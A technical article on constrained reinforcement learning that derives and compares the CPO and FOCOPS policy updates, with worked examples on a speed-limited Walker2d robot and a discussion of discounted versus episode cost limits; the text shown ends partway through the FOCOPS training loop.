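# First-order two-step updates for constrained reinforcement learning: FOCOPS, CUP and the choice of KL or L2 projection

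## The constrained update problem and how CPO solves it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second total, called the cost, and a limit on it. The reward might measure how far a robot walks, while the cost might measure how fast it goes or how often it touches something hazardous. Researchers study it mainly for safety, because a designer can often say how much of a bad outcome is acceptable without being able to say how much reward avoiding it is worth.

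Subtracting a fixed penalty for costs from the reward works only if the penalty weight is chosen carefully. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe strip. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Their algorithm, CPO, takes the cost limit as given and recalculates the weight at every update. It is laborious to code because it uses second-order methods, which require curvature as well as gradients.

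Later work split the update into two steps. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) still uses second-order mathematics. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS; Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) and Constrained Update Projection (CUP; 2022) need only ordinary gradients. All three methods start from CPO's update problem.

### A walker with a speed limit

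Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. At every time step, its controller receives a state (joint angles, velocities, and the height and lean of the torso) and outputs an action, a torque for each joint. The robot earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, and loses a little for effort. In the version that Zhang and colleagues set up, each step also has a cost equal to the robot's forward speed. The robot would earn more reward by running, but the limit on cost keeps it to a walking speed.

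The formal name for such a task is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward, one or more costs, and a limit for each cost. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Here a neural network with parameters θ computes that distribution, usually by giving the centre of a bell curve for each torque. The return J and the cost return J_C of a policy are its expected discounted totals:

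J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c_t ]

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t. The discount factor γ lies slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less; at γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a cost now. Write b for the cost limit and e = J_C − b for the excess. A policy is feasible when e is zero or negative, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return.

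This limit applies to the average cost, so a policy whose cost return equals b is feasible even though a good share of its individual episodes can exceed b. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a stricter formulation that bounds the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach. CPO and its successors do not guarantee such a bound.

### Advantages and how to estimate them

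To improve a policy one has to know which actions were better than usual. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onward under the current policy, and Q(s, a) the same quantity when the first action is a. The advantage is the difference,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and the cost advantage A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) has the same form with cost in place of reward. Suppose the walker is in a state from which it can expect an onward cost of 80, and a hard push with the left leg would raise that to 80.7. The push then has a cost advantage of 0.7. Averaged over the policy's own choice of actions, the advantage in any state is zero, since the policy cannot do better than its own average.

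Nobody has Q and V exactly. In practice a second neural network, the critic, learns an estimate of V_C from the observed costs (another does the same for reward), and generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced, combines the critic's estimates with the costs that the robot actually incurred. It starts from the one-step error of the critic,

ε_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t),

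which is positive when a step turned out costlier than the critic's estimate. It then adds up the errors of the following steps with shrinking weights:

Â_C(s_t, a_t) = ε_t + (γβ)ε_{t+1} + (γβ)²ε_{t+2} + …

The GAE parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. (Most papers call it λ, but FOCOPS uses that letter for something else.) At β = 0 the estimate depends on one step and the critic, so a poor critic biases it. Raising β to 1 makes the estimate depend on the whole observed future, which removes most of that bias but adds a lot of noise. With errors of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 on three successive steps, and γ = 0.99, the estimate is 0.70 at β = 0, about 1.00 at β = 0.5 and 1.49 at β = 1.

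Achiam and colleagues set this parameter to 0.95 for the reward advantages on every task, but for their four-legged and humanoid robots they had to set it below 1 for the cost advantages. At 1, the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. They chose 0.5 after a search, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues later used 0.95 for both reward and cost advantages.

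### Judging a new policy on the old policy's data

In each round of training, the current policy π_k controls the robot for a few thousand steps, and the algorithm uses the recorded data to choose the next policy. The next policy must stay within the limit, but the only direct way to learn a policy's cost return is to run it. Running every candidate on the robot would multiply the data needed and expose the robot to unsafe policies.

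Reweighting the old episodes by how likely the new policy was to produce them is unreliable when episodes are long, because a handful of episodes would dominate the estimate. The weight of an episode is a product of one probability ratio per step, and ratios that are each only 1% above 1 multiply to about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

CPO's way round this begins with an exact identity from earlier work by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The difference in cost return between a new policy π and the old one is

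J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where A_C belongs to the old policy, while both the actions and the states come from the new one. (The states follow the discounted state distribution, in which early visits weigh more than late ones; the factor 1/(1 − γ) undoes its normalisation.) The actions are no difficulty. The algorithm multiplies each recorded cost advantage by the single ratio π(a|s)/π_k(a|s), so an action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 counts one and a half times. The states are the difficulty, because how often the new policy visits each of them is exactly what the old data leave out. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the old policy's states in their place, and obtain the surrogate constraint

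J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ b,

with states from π_k and actions from π. Every term in it can come from recorded data.

Suppose the walker's cost limit is 81.89, the value Zhang and colleagues used, and its current cost return is 80, so the return can rise by at most 1.89. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the new policy's actions can add at most 0.0189 more cost on average than the old policy's. The same factor multiplies small errors in the estimated cost advantages.

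Using the old policy's states in place of the new policy's is accurate only while the two policies behave alike. The surrogate matches the true cost return in both value and gradient at the old policy, but the error grows as the new policy moves away from it. For example, a new policy that leans further forward will soon put the walker into fast, tilted states that are rare in the old data, and the surrogate does not account for the extra time spent there. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to the average distance between the two policies' action distributions, and they use this to derive a worst-case bound on how far one update can overshoot the cost limit.

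So the update needs a leash. CPO, like the unconstrained method TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) on which it builds, measures the distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a state s this is

KL(π‖π_k) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ),

summed over actions. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric: from an even choice between two actions to a 90:10 choice it is 0.51 one way round and 0.37 the other. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from π_k, averaged over the old policy's states, is at most δ. A common value is δ = 0.01. For a robot with one motor and a bell-curve policy of fixed width, that allows the centre of the curve to move by about 14% of its standard deviation in one update.

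The full problem is to choose the policy that maximises the expected reward advantage E[A(s, a)], subject to the surrogate constraint and the trust region. CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP differ in how they solve or rearrange this problem.

### CPO's update, step by step

Neural networks have too many parameters for this problem to be solved exactly, so CPO replaces it with a simpler problem that is nearly the same close to the current parameters θ_k. Let Δθ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the reward objective, and a the gradient of the surrogate cost, including its factor 1/(1 − γ). (In this literature, a also means an action when it appears beside a state.) To first order, the step changes reward by gᵀΔθ and cost by aᵀΔθ.

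A first-order approximation will not do for the KL divergence. At the old policy the divergence is zero and so is its gradient, since zero is its lowest possible value, and the first term that matters is the quadratic one, ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. The matrix H is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly each small change of the parameters, alone or in combination, alters the action probabilities. Two networks can differ by the same Δθ in plain distance while one of them behaves almost as before and the other quite differently, and H is what tells these cases apart. The simplified problem reads:

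maximise gᵀΔθ  subject to  e + aᵀΔθ ≤ 0  and  ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Its solution involves H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a, the gradients corrected for curvature. H is too large to invert directly. The humanoid in CPO's experiments had 102 state variables, 10 action variables and two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Even this small network has about 9,000 policy parameters, so H has about 81 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method to solve Hx = g by successive corrections, each of which needs only the product of H with one vector. Automatic differentiation software computes that product without storing H by differentiating the KL divergence once, taking the inner product with the vector, and differentiating again. CPO then solves Hx = a in the same way.

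In exact arithmetic, the method reaches the answer after at most as many corrections as there are parameters. Implementations stop far earlier; Zhang and colleagues limited their version of CPO to ten corrections. A two-parameter example shows the effect of stopping early. If H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and g = (8, 2), the exact answer is (2, 2). The method gives (2.09, 0.52) after one correction and the exact answer after two. Implementations also add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, called damping, so that directions with almost no curvature do not produce enormous steps. Zhang and colleagues used 0.01, while the default in FSRL, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, is 0.1. Two implementations of CPO can therefore take different steps from the same data.

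What remains is small. The constrained problem in thousands of unknowns has a dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are one multiplier per constraint. With a single cost there are two: η for the trust region, and the cost multiplier ν, which is the price of cost in units of reward. Given these, the step is

Δθ = H⁻¹(g − νa) / η.

The multipliers follow from three numbers, q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹a and s = aᵀH⁻¹a. A program can first set ν = 0 and η = √(q/2δ), which gives the step TRPO would take with no regard to cost. If that step satisfies e + aᵀΔθ ≤ 0, it is the answer. If it does not, and some other step inside the trust region does, both constraints bind and

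η = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − e²/s) ),  ν = (r + ηe) / s.

The formulas in the CPO paper are inconsistent by a factor of two. The problem in the main text has a ½ in front of ΔθᵀHΔθ, but the dual printed beneath it and the closed-form solution in the appendix are for a constraint without the ½. The formulas above therefore have 2δ where the appendix has δ. Using δ would shorten the steps by a factor of √2. The appendix also minimises where the main text maximises, which flips the signs of g and r.

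The two-parameter case can model the walker in simplified form. The first parameter controls stride length, which raises both reward and cost, and the second controls economy of effort, which raises only reward. With H and g as above, a = (4, 0) and δ = 0.01, we get q = 20, r = 8 and s = 4. The step then depends on how far the current policy's cost is below the limit.

| Excess e before the update | What CPO does | ν | Δθ | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
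|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Ignores the limit | 0 | (0.063, 0.063) | +0.63 | +0.25 |
| −0.1 | Stops at the limit | 1.62 | (0.025, 0.132) | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| +0.1 | Returns to the limit | 2.38 | (−0.025, 0.132) | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| +0.5 | Recovery step | – | (−0.071, 0) | −0.57 | −0.28 |

When the robot is well below the limit, CPO lengthens the stride and improves economy together. When it is close to the limit, CPO uses most of the step to improve economy, which doesn't reduce reward. When it is just over the limit, CPO shortens the stride and still gains a little reward. CPO computes ν from scratch in each case. Primal–dual methods carry ν over from one update to the next and adjust it with a learning rate, so it can lag behind when the robot suddenly learns a faster gait.

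Because the proposed step comes from approximations, CPO checks it with a backtracking line search before accepting it. It puts the proposed parameters into the real network and computes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence on the recorded data. If either is too high, it shrinks the step by a fixed factor and tries again. Zhang and colleagues used a factor of 0.8 and at most ten reductions, so the step could shrink to about 11% of its original length. The search needs no new data from the robot, but the surrogate cost is still an estimate from the old policy's states. A step can therefore pass the check and produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

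### When no step satisfies the limit

In the last row of the table, the simplified problem has no solution. A step inside the trust region can reduce the cost by at most √(2δs), which is 0.28 in the example, but the excess is 0.5. Yang and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the current policy breaks the limit, which may result from a bad earlier update or from starting training with an infeasible policy.

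CPO then drops the reward altogether and takes the step that lowers cost fastest within the trust region:

Δθ = −√( 2δ / (aᵀH⁻¹a) ) · H⁻¹a

A line search follows here too. In the example, this recovery step reduces the excess from 0.5 to about 0.22, and if the gradients stay the same, the next update is an ordinary one. The step also lowers predicted reward by 0.57, because its direction does not depend on the reward gradient. A policy that stays near the limit can repeat this pattern when estimates are noisy, gaining reward in one update and losing it in the next. PCPO's projection step and FOCOPS's running multiplier are meant to avoid this.

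### Where the errors come from

Zhang and colleagues trace CPO's problems to three sources. One is sampling, since the algorithm estimates J_C, the advantages and the gradients from a finite batch. Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update. Zhang and colleagues collected only 2,048 in their speed-limit tasks, where episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so the estimate of J_C can come from as few as two complete episodes.

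Another source of error is the Taylor approximation, which replaces the reward and cost functions with linear ones and the divergence with a quadratic. This error grows with the length of the step, so a smaller δ reduces it but slows learning. The last source is the inexact inversion of H, because conjugate gradients stop early and damping changes the matrix. Zhang and colleagues designed FOCOPS to remove the Taylor and inversion errors. FOCOPS still has sampling error, as does any method that learns from data.

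As a precaution, CPO can aim below the limit. Achiam and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the cost of being in an unsafe state. The term is the probability, estimated by a small network trained alongside the policy, that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. The sum is never less than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the sum within the limit also keeps the cost within it. The added term also provides a gradient before the first violation, when the original cost is still zero. In their comparison, this almost completely made up for the approximation errors, though CPO came close to keeping the limit without it. The method suits hazard-type costs. For a speed limit, where cost accrues at every step, lowering b has much the same effect.

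### Discounted and undiscounted limits

A cost limit is meaningful only when it is clear which sum of costs it applies to. The theory above uses the discounted sum, but many benchmarks set their limits on the undiscounted total over an episode. Applying such a limit to the discounted sum can make the constraint inactive without producing an error message.

Take the walker in the later benchmark suite Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, where a step costs 1 if the speed exceeds a threshold (2.3415 for Walker2d) and 0 otherwise. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which trains on tasks of this kind, sets the episode limit at 25. Over 1,000 steps that is an average of 0.025 per step, or one step in forty above the threshold. Discounted at γ = 0.99, the same behaviour adds up to

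0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5.

A program that compares this discounted sum with 25 computes an excess of −22.5 and optimizes only reward. The limit would bind only once the walker was speeding on one step in four, for an episode total of 250. The error would not be visible in the training log, because the cost the program measures stays under the limit it uses throughout training.

The remedy is to multiply the episode limit by (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T), where T is the length of the episode. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the factor is about 0.1, so a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. Zifan Wu's *CAL* code (2024), written for a different safe reinforcement learning method, applies this conversion to its Safety-Gym navigation tasks. The conversion assumes that cost is spread evenly over the episode. The discounted sum is about 22 if the walker does all of its speeding in the first 25 steps, but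 only about 0.001 if it does so in the last 25. If the late part of an episode matters, it is better to raise γ for the cost or constrain the undiscounted total.

The PCPO code in OmniSafe, another library, instead computes the excess e by subtracting the limit from the logged cost of whole episodes, so a limit of 25 applies to the episode total, as the benchmark intends. But if the cost gradient comes from discounted advantages, e and aᵀΔθ are on different scales. An excess of 5 in the episode total corresponds to about 0.5 in the discounted sum, so an update that uses 5 will aim for a correction about ten times too large and trigger recovery more often than necessary.

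The same question applies to the limits in the FOCOPS experiments, whose tasks later papers reuse. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the limit is 103.12 on a cost equal to speed. This allows an average of only 0.10 metres per second if the limit applies to the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps, but about 1.03 if it applies to the discounted sum at γ = 0.99. The pseudocode from Zhang and colleagues estimates the cost return as Σγᵗc_t, averaged over episodes, and compares it with the limit to adjust ν. Their table of settings lists a cost discount of 0.99.

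The reported rewards also suggest that the costs are discounted sums. According to the documentation of Gymnasium, the library that maintains these robots, Ant earns 1 for each step it stays healthy plus a reward for forward motion, less some penalties. The FOCOPS agent earned 1,830 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so at least 830 must have come from moving forward. The robot therefore averaged at least 0.83 metres per second, and the undiscounted sum of its speeds was at least 830. The reported cost was 102.75, so it must be a discounted sum. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, allows a tighter check because its reward is simpler. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021) describes it as just forward speed less a control penalty, so a reward of 1,612 implies an average speed of at least 1.61 metres per second. The reported cost of 152.36 implies an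 average speed of 1.52 if discounted and 0.15 if not. The small shortfall fits a robot that starts from rest, since discounting gives the slow first steps the most weight.

The FOCOPS speed limits are therefore almost certainly discounted sums. Readers can check this in the released code, *Implementation for First Order Constraint Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS)*, where the `velocity` option selects these tasks. If so, the limit of 81.89 for Walker2d corresponds to a speed of about 0.82 metres per second, while Safety-Gymnasium sets its threshold for the same robot at 2.34. Both figures are half the speed of an agent trained without constraints for a million steps, but FOCOPS limits the average speed, whereas Safety-Gymnasium sets a speed that the robot may exceed only occasionally. A walker trained under the Safety-Gymnasium rule can move almost three times as fast, so its reward is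 weak evidence of how an algorithm would perform under the FOCOPS limit.

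## FOCOPS, step one: solving for the best allowed policy

CPO needs Taylor approximations and the matrix H because it looks for the next policy by changing a network's parameters. FOCOPS first solves the same update problem over all policies, including those that no network of the given shape can represent, and then fits the network to the solution. Zhang and colleagues call this solution the optimal update policy, π*. Without the network, the problem is convex and its solution can be written in one line, even though the set of policies is larger.

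### Why the problem is convex without the network

Picture a policy as a table with one row per state and one column per action, where each cell holds the probability π(a|s). Any table with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one is a policy. Over such tables, the update problem is:

maximise E[A(s, a)]  subject to  E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ −(1 − γ)e  and  E[KL(π‖π_k)] ≤ δ

The cost constraint is CPO's surrogate constraint multiplied through by 1 − γ. In the earlier walker example, its right-hand side is 0.0189.

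The objective is Σ d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a), summed over states and actions, where d(s) is how often the old policy π_k visits state s. Both d and A come from the old policy and stay fixed, so the objective is linear in the action probabilities, as is the expected cost advantage. The KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a half-and-half mixture of two policies from π_k is at most the average of their two divergences. Any mixture of two allowed policies is therefore also allowed, and an allowed policy that no small allowed change can improve is the best allowed policy overall.

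The objective is linear in π only because d measures how often the old policy visits each state. If d were computed from the new policy instead, it would change with π.

It also depends on optimizing over all policies, not only those a network can represent. Suppose a network outputs a bell curve for each torque. One setting of its parameters centres the curve on a strong forward torque, and another centres it on a strong backward torque. An equal mixture of these two policies has two humps, which the network cannot produce, so the policies it can represent do not form a convex set. The expected advantage is also not a linear function of the network's parameters.

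### Deriving the target policy

The derivation puts a price on each constraint, λ for divergence and ν for cost, and subtracts the priced violations from the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L = E[A] − ν(E[A_C] + (1 − γ)e) − λ(E[KL] − δ)

The constraints link the states, because a policy could change a lot in one state and make up for it by changing little in another. Once fixed prices replace the constraints, that link disappears and each state becomes a separate problem:

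maximise Σ π(a|s) [ A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a) − λ log( π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ) ]

The sum runs over actions, and the probabilities must add up to one. With a multiplier ζ for that last condition, the derivative with respect to π(a|s) is zero when

A − νA_C − λ( log(π/π_k) + 1 ) + ζ = 0.

Solving for π gives the target policy:

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp( (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ ) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the sum over actions of π_k(a|s) · exp((A − νA_C)/λ), which makes the probabilities add up to one. The FOCOPS appendix has ζ/λ + 1 in the exponent where the algebra gives ζ/λ − 1, but this error doesn't change the result because Z(s) absorbs the constant either way.

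The formula multiplies each old probability by a factor that rises with the action's reward advantage and falls with its cost advantage, then rescales the results so they sum to one. The temperature λ controls how much the policy changes. When λ is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest A − νA_C, and when λ is very large, the policy barely changes. CPO's step, H⁻¹(g − νa)/η, follows the same pattern, with gradients in place of advantages and η in place of λ.

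It remains to find the right prices. Substituting π* into the Lagrangian cancels everything in the expectation except log Z, which leaves the dual problem:

minimise λδ − ν(1 − γ)e + λE[log Z(s)]  over λ, ν ≥ 0

The dual problem has two unknowns, λ and ν, however many states and actions there are, and each additional cost constraint would add one more. The dual's derivative with respect to λ is δ minus the average divergence of π* from π_k. Its derivative with respect to ν is the permitted cost advantage minus the cost advantage of π*. If both multipliers are positive at the minimum, both derivatives are zero there, so π* lies exactly on the edge of the trust region and at the cost limit. If the cost limit does not bind, ν is zero. λ and ν depend on the user's choices of δ and b only through the dual.

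### Where the proof needs a feasible old policy

Zhang and colleagues state the result for a feasible old policy. The proof uses feasibility only to show that the dual has the same optimal value as the original problem. For a convex problem, this holds if at least one policy satisfies the cost constraint and lies strictly inside the trust region (Slater's condition). Zhang and colleagues use the old policy as the example. Its divergence from itself is zero, which is less than δ, and its expected cost advantage is zero, which satisfies the constraint as long as e is not positive.

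A feasible old policy is sufficient but not necessary, since any other policy strictly inside the trust region that meets the limit would also do. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that such a policy exists. Its method, CVPO, has a target of the same form. When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, the dual has no finite solution, and ν grows without bound until only cost matters, much as in CPO's recovery step. To make this rare, CVPO allows more divergence when solving for the target than when fitting the network, so that the last feasible policy stays inside the trust region used for the target even after a bad fit.

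FOCOPS has no separate recovery step, because its formula gives a valid target for any positive λ and any ν. In the speed-limit task for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, training starts from a policy that breaks the limit, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Zhang and colleagues report that ν rose until the policy met the limit.

### A state with three actions

Suppose that in some state the walker can only ease off, straighten up or push hard, and the old policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their reward advantages are −1, 1 and 1, and their cost advantages are −1, 0 and 2.5. Both sets average to zero under the old policy, as advantages must. The temperature is 1.5, the value used in the FOCOPS speed-limit experiments.

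With ν = 0, the formula multiplies the probability of easing off by exp(−1/1.5) ≈ 0.51 and the other two by exp(1/1.5) ≈ 1.95. The products are 0.257, 0.584 and 0.390, which sum to Z = 1.231. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.209, 0.475 and 0.317. With ν = 1, the values of A − νA_C are 0, 1 and −1.5. The cost term for pushing hard now outweighs the reward term, so its probability falls to 0.064.

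| Policy | Ease off | Straighten up | Push hard | Expected A | Expected A_C | KL from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 1.5, ν = 0 | 0.209 | 0.475 | 0.317 | +0.58 | +0.58 | 0.181 |
| λ = 1.5, ν = 1 | 0.432 | 0.505 | 0.064 | +0.14 | −0.27 | 0.126 |
| Dual solution: λ = 3.44, ν = 0.53 | 0.428 | 0.394 | 0.179 | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.020 |

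The trust region in those experiments was δ = 0.02, so the target for ν = 1 is more than six times the allowed distance from the old policy. One such state would not break the constraint, which applies to the average over states, but at a fixed λ nothing ensures that the distances at other states are small enough to compensate.

The last row shows the dual solution for this state alone, with δ = 0.02 and the walker's permitted cost advantage of 0.0189. It earns slightly more reward than the target for ν = 1 (0.145 against 0.136) with less than a sixth of the divergence. The targets for the hand-picked values of ν lose reward by reducing a cost that was already within the limit.

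In the same state, a policy with a divergence of at most 0.02 can lower the expected cost advantage to about −0.25. If every state were like this one, the update problem would remain feasible until the old policy exceeded its cost limit by about 25.

The mismatch between λ and δ can also occur with other numbers. For small changes, the divergence of the target is roughly the variance of A − νA_C divided by 2λ². Zhang and colleagues rescale the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the reward advantages in the example already have. With ν = 0 and λ = 1.5, the divergence is therefore about 0.22, and reaching 0.02 would take a λ of about 5. Part of the variance in real batches is estimation noise, so a target built from the true advantages would move less. Even so, choosing λ by hand does not keep the target inside the trust region.

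With λ fixed, the divergence term is a penalty instead of a limit. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a later safe reinforcement learning method, describes FOCOPS as replacing the trust-region constraint with a KL-regularised update. In practice, a stopping rule in the fitting step keeps the new policy near the old one.

### Why FOCOPS does not solve the dual

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for not solving the dual. The normalising term Z(s) is often a sum or integral over a high-dimensional set of actions, and the best λ and ν change at every update. CPO's humanoid has ten action variables, so a grid with ten values per variable has ten billion points, and solving the dual would require a sum over such a grid for every state.

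Sampling would avoid the grid, but the data normally contain only one action for each recorded state. The critics estimate V, not Q, so they can't be used to evaluate the other actions. From one action, the estimate of Z(s) is exp((A − νA_C)/λ). Its logarithm is (A − νA_C)/λ, which averages to zero under the old policy, whereas the true log Z in the example is 0.147 at ν = 1. If log Z is zero everywhere, the dual reduces to λδ − ν(1 − γ)e. For a policy below its cost limit, that expression is smallest at λ = ν = 0, where neither divergence nor cost is penalized.

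FOCOPS therefore fixes λ after trying several values and adjusts ν gradually during training. Zhang and colleagues defend the fixed λ by pointing to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a similar temperature works reasonably well when held constant. But the relative scale of reward and divergence is arbitrary, so a temperature that suits one task may not suit another. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses a hard limit on divergence for this reason. Rescaling the advantages removes much of this problem for FOCOPS, but it does not compensate for changes in how noisy the estimates are.

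### Earlier methods that solve first and fit afterwards

Earlier methods used the same exponential formula as FOCOPS, and they differ mainly in how they handle the normalising sum. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) maximised expected reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence between the new policy and the data. Their limit covers states and actions jointly, so the dual has a single sum over the whole batch, with one term per recorded sample, instead of a separate sum for each state. A standard optimiser then finds the temperature. The new policy is the old one times an exponential of the Bellman error, the one-step error that GAE adds up.

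The tests were small. In one, the method learned which stroke to use in simulated table tennis. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, it could stall at about 39%, while a better starting policy led to success rates as high as 59%. *V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier attempts to combine the method with neural networks had performed very poorly.

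Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) made the approach work with large networks. Abdolmaleki and colleagues train a critic for Q that can score any action in any state, so they can estimate the sum from several sampled actions per state without running the robot again. They set the temperature by solving a convex dual problem, then train the network to imitate the reweighted actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this last step as projecting the nonparametric policy back into the set of policies that the network can represent.

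MPO also provides some evidence that solving without the network is worthwhile. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced the nonparametric target with a parametric one, final performance fell only slightly but learning was slower. They attribute this to the tighter divergence limit the parametric version needed.

V-MPO, by Song and colleagues, adapts its temperature without learning a Q-function. Like FOCOPS, it uses a V critic and mostly fresh data. It normalises the exponential weights over the batch and uses only the half of the samples with the highest advantages. It retunes the temperature throughout training because the best value changes between iterations. FOCOPS could therefore have adapted λ with a similar pooled approximation, even though it could not solve the exact dual.

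The closest ancestor of FOCOPS is supervised policy update (SPU), by the same three researchers. In *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vuong, Zhang and Ross (2018) solved the trust-region problem without a cost limit and obtained π_k · exp(A/λ)/Z. In their theorem, λ is set so that the average divergence equals δ, and any state where the policy would still move too far gets its own higher temperature. For the practical algorithm, they tuned λ directly, used the same value in every state and excluded states where the policy had already moved too far. FOCOPS keeps all three simplifications. Song and colleagues argue that SPU makes so little direct use of its nonparametric solution that it is closer to an ordinary policy-gradient method. The same could be said of FOCOPS, which never computes π* and uses only the gradient that follows from it.

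FOCOPS added the cost limit to this scheme. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, had already used MPO with an adjustable multiplier on constrained problems, including a reaching task on a real robot arm. They mostly minimised a cost, such as control effort, while requiring a minimum reward. Their multiplier combines the reward and cost values into one number, which MPO treats as an ordinary value, so the target again has the exponential form. Zhang and colleagues' belief that FOCOPS was the first algorithm to apply these ideas to cost-constrained reinforcement learning is therefore too broad.

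FOCOPS is new in that it puts the cost limit and the trust region in the same problem. Solving one dual problem then gives both multipliers, and CPO's bound on how far an update can exceed the cost limit also applies to the resulting policy. This difference is larger in the theory than in the code, which keeps λ constant and changes ν in small steps, much as Bohez and colleagues update their multiplier.

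CVPO later solved the dual with a cost limit. Like MPO, it learns Q-functions, one for reward and one for cost, and samples several actions for each state in a batch. Liu and colleagues prove that the dual is convex, with a unique solution unless the reward or cost values are constant or proportional to each other. The FOCOPS theorem covers all policies, although their appendix describes FOCOPS as optimising over parametric ones. They acknowledge that solving a convex problem at every update takes a lot of computation. CVPO controlled costs better than most of the methods they tested, but they did not test FOCOPS, and CVPO also reuses old data, so we can't tell from these results how much FOCOPS loses by fixing λ.

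## FOCOPS, step two: fitting the network and adjusting the cost multiplier

The target policy π* is a formula, but the robot runs a network. FOCOPS therefore trains the network towards the target. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the recorded states:

L(θ) = E[ KL(π_θ‖π*) ]

The gradient of this loss can be computed without the normalising sum Z(s), which is needed to evaluate π* and makes the dual problem impractical to solve.

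### Why the normalising sum drops out

In a single state, the divergence is the sum over actions of π_θ log(π_θ/π*). Substituting the formula for π* splits it into three parts:

KL(π_θ‖π*) = KL(π_θ‖π_k) − (1/λ) Σ π_θ(a|s)(A − νA_C) + log Z(s)

Z(s) depends on the old policy, the advantages, λ and ν, but not on the network parameters θ being trained, so its gradient is zero. The middle part is an average over the new policy's actions, and the data contain the old policy's. Weighting each recorded action by the ratio π_θ/π_k corrects for this, as in CPO's surrogate. What remains is

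∇KL(π_θ‖π*) = ∇KL(π_θ‖π_k) − (1/λ) E[ (∇π_θ(a|s) / π_k(a|s)) (A − νA_C) ],

with actions from π_k. For bell-curve policies the first term has an exact formula, and one recorded action per state is enough to estimate the second.

Z(s) drops out of the gradient because FOCOPS minimises KL(π_θ‖π*). With the order reversed, as KL(π*‖π_θ), the training weight of each action would be exp((A − νA_C)/λ)/Z(s), and Z(s) would stay in the gradient. MPO uses this reversed order to train its network to imitate reweighted actions, so it has to normalise its weights.

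When an update begins, the network still equals the old policy and the gradient of the KL term is zero, so the first step is an ordinary policy-gradient step on the combined advantage A − νA_C. In the earlier three-action state with ν = 1, this step raises the network's score for straightening up, lowers the score for pushing hard by the same amount, and leaves the score for easing off unchanged. As the policy moves, the KL term grows and pulls it back toward the old policy. The two terms would balance at the target, where the probabilities are 0.43, 0.50 and 0.06. But if training stops at a divergence of 0.02, the policy reaches only about 0.47, 0.38 and 0.15.

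### The training loop

With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for the speed-limit tasks, one round of FOCOPS runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy π_k for 2,048 steps and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the cost return J_C by averaging the discounted cost over the episodes in the batch.
3. Estimate A and A_C with GAE, compute the critics' training targets, and rescale the advantages over the batch.
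4. Update ν from the excess J_C − b.
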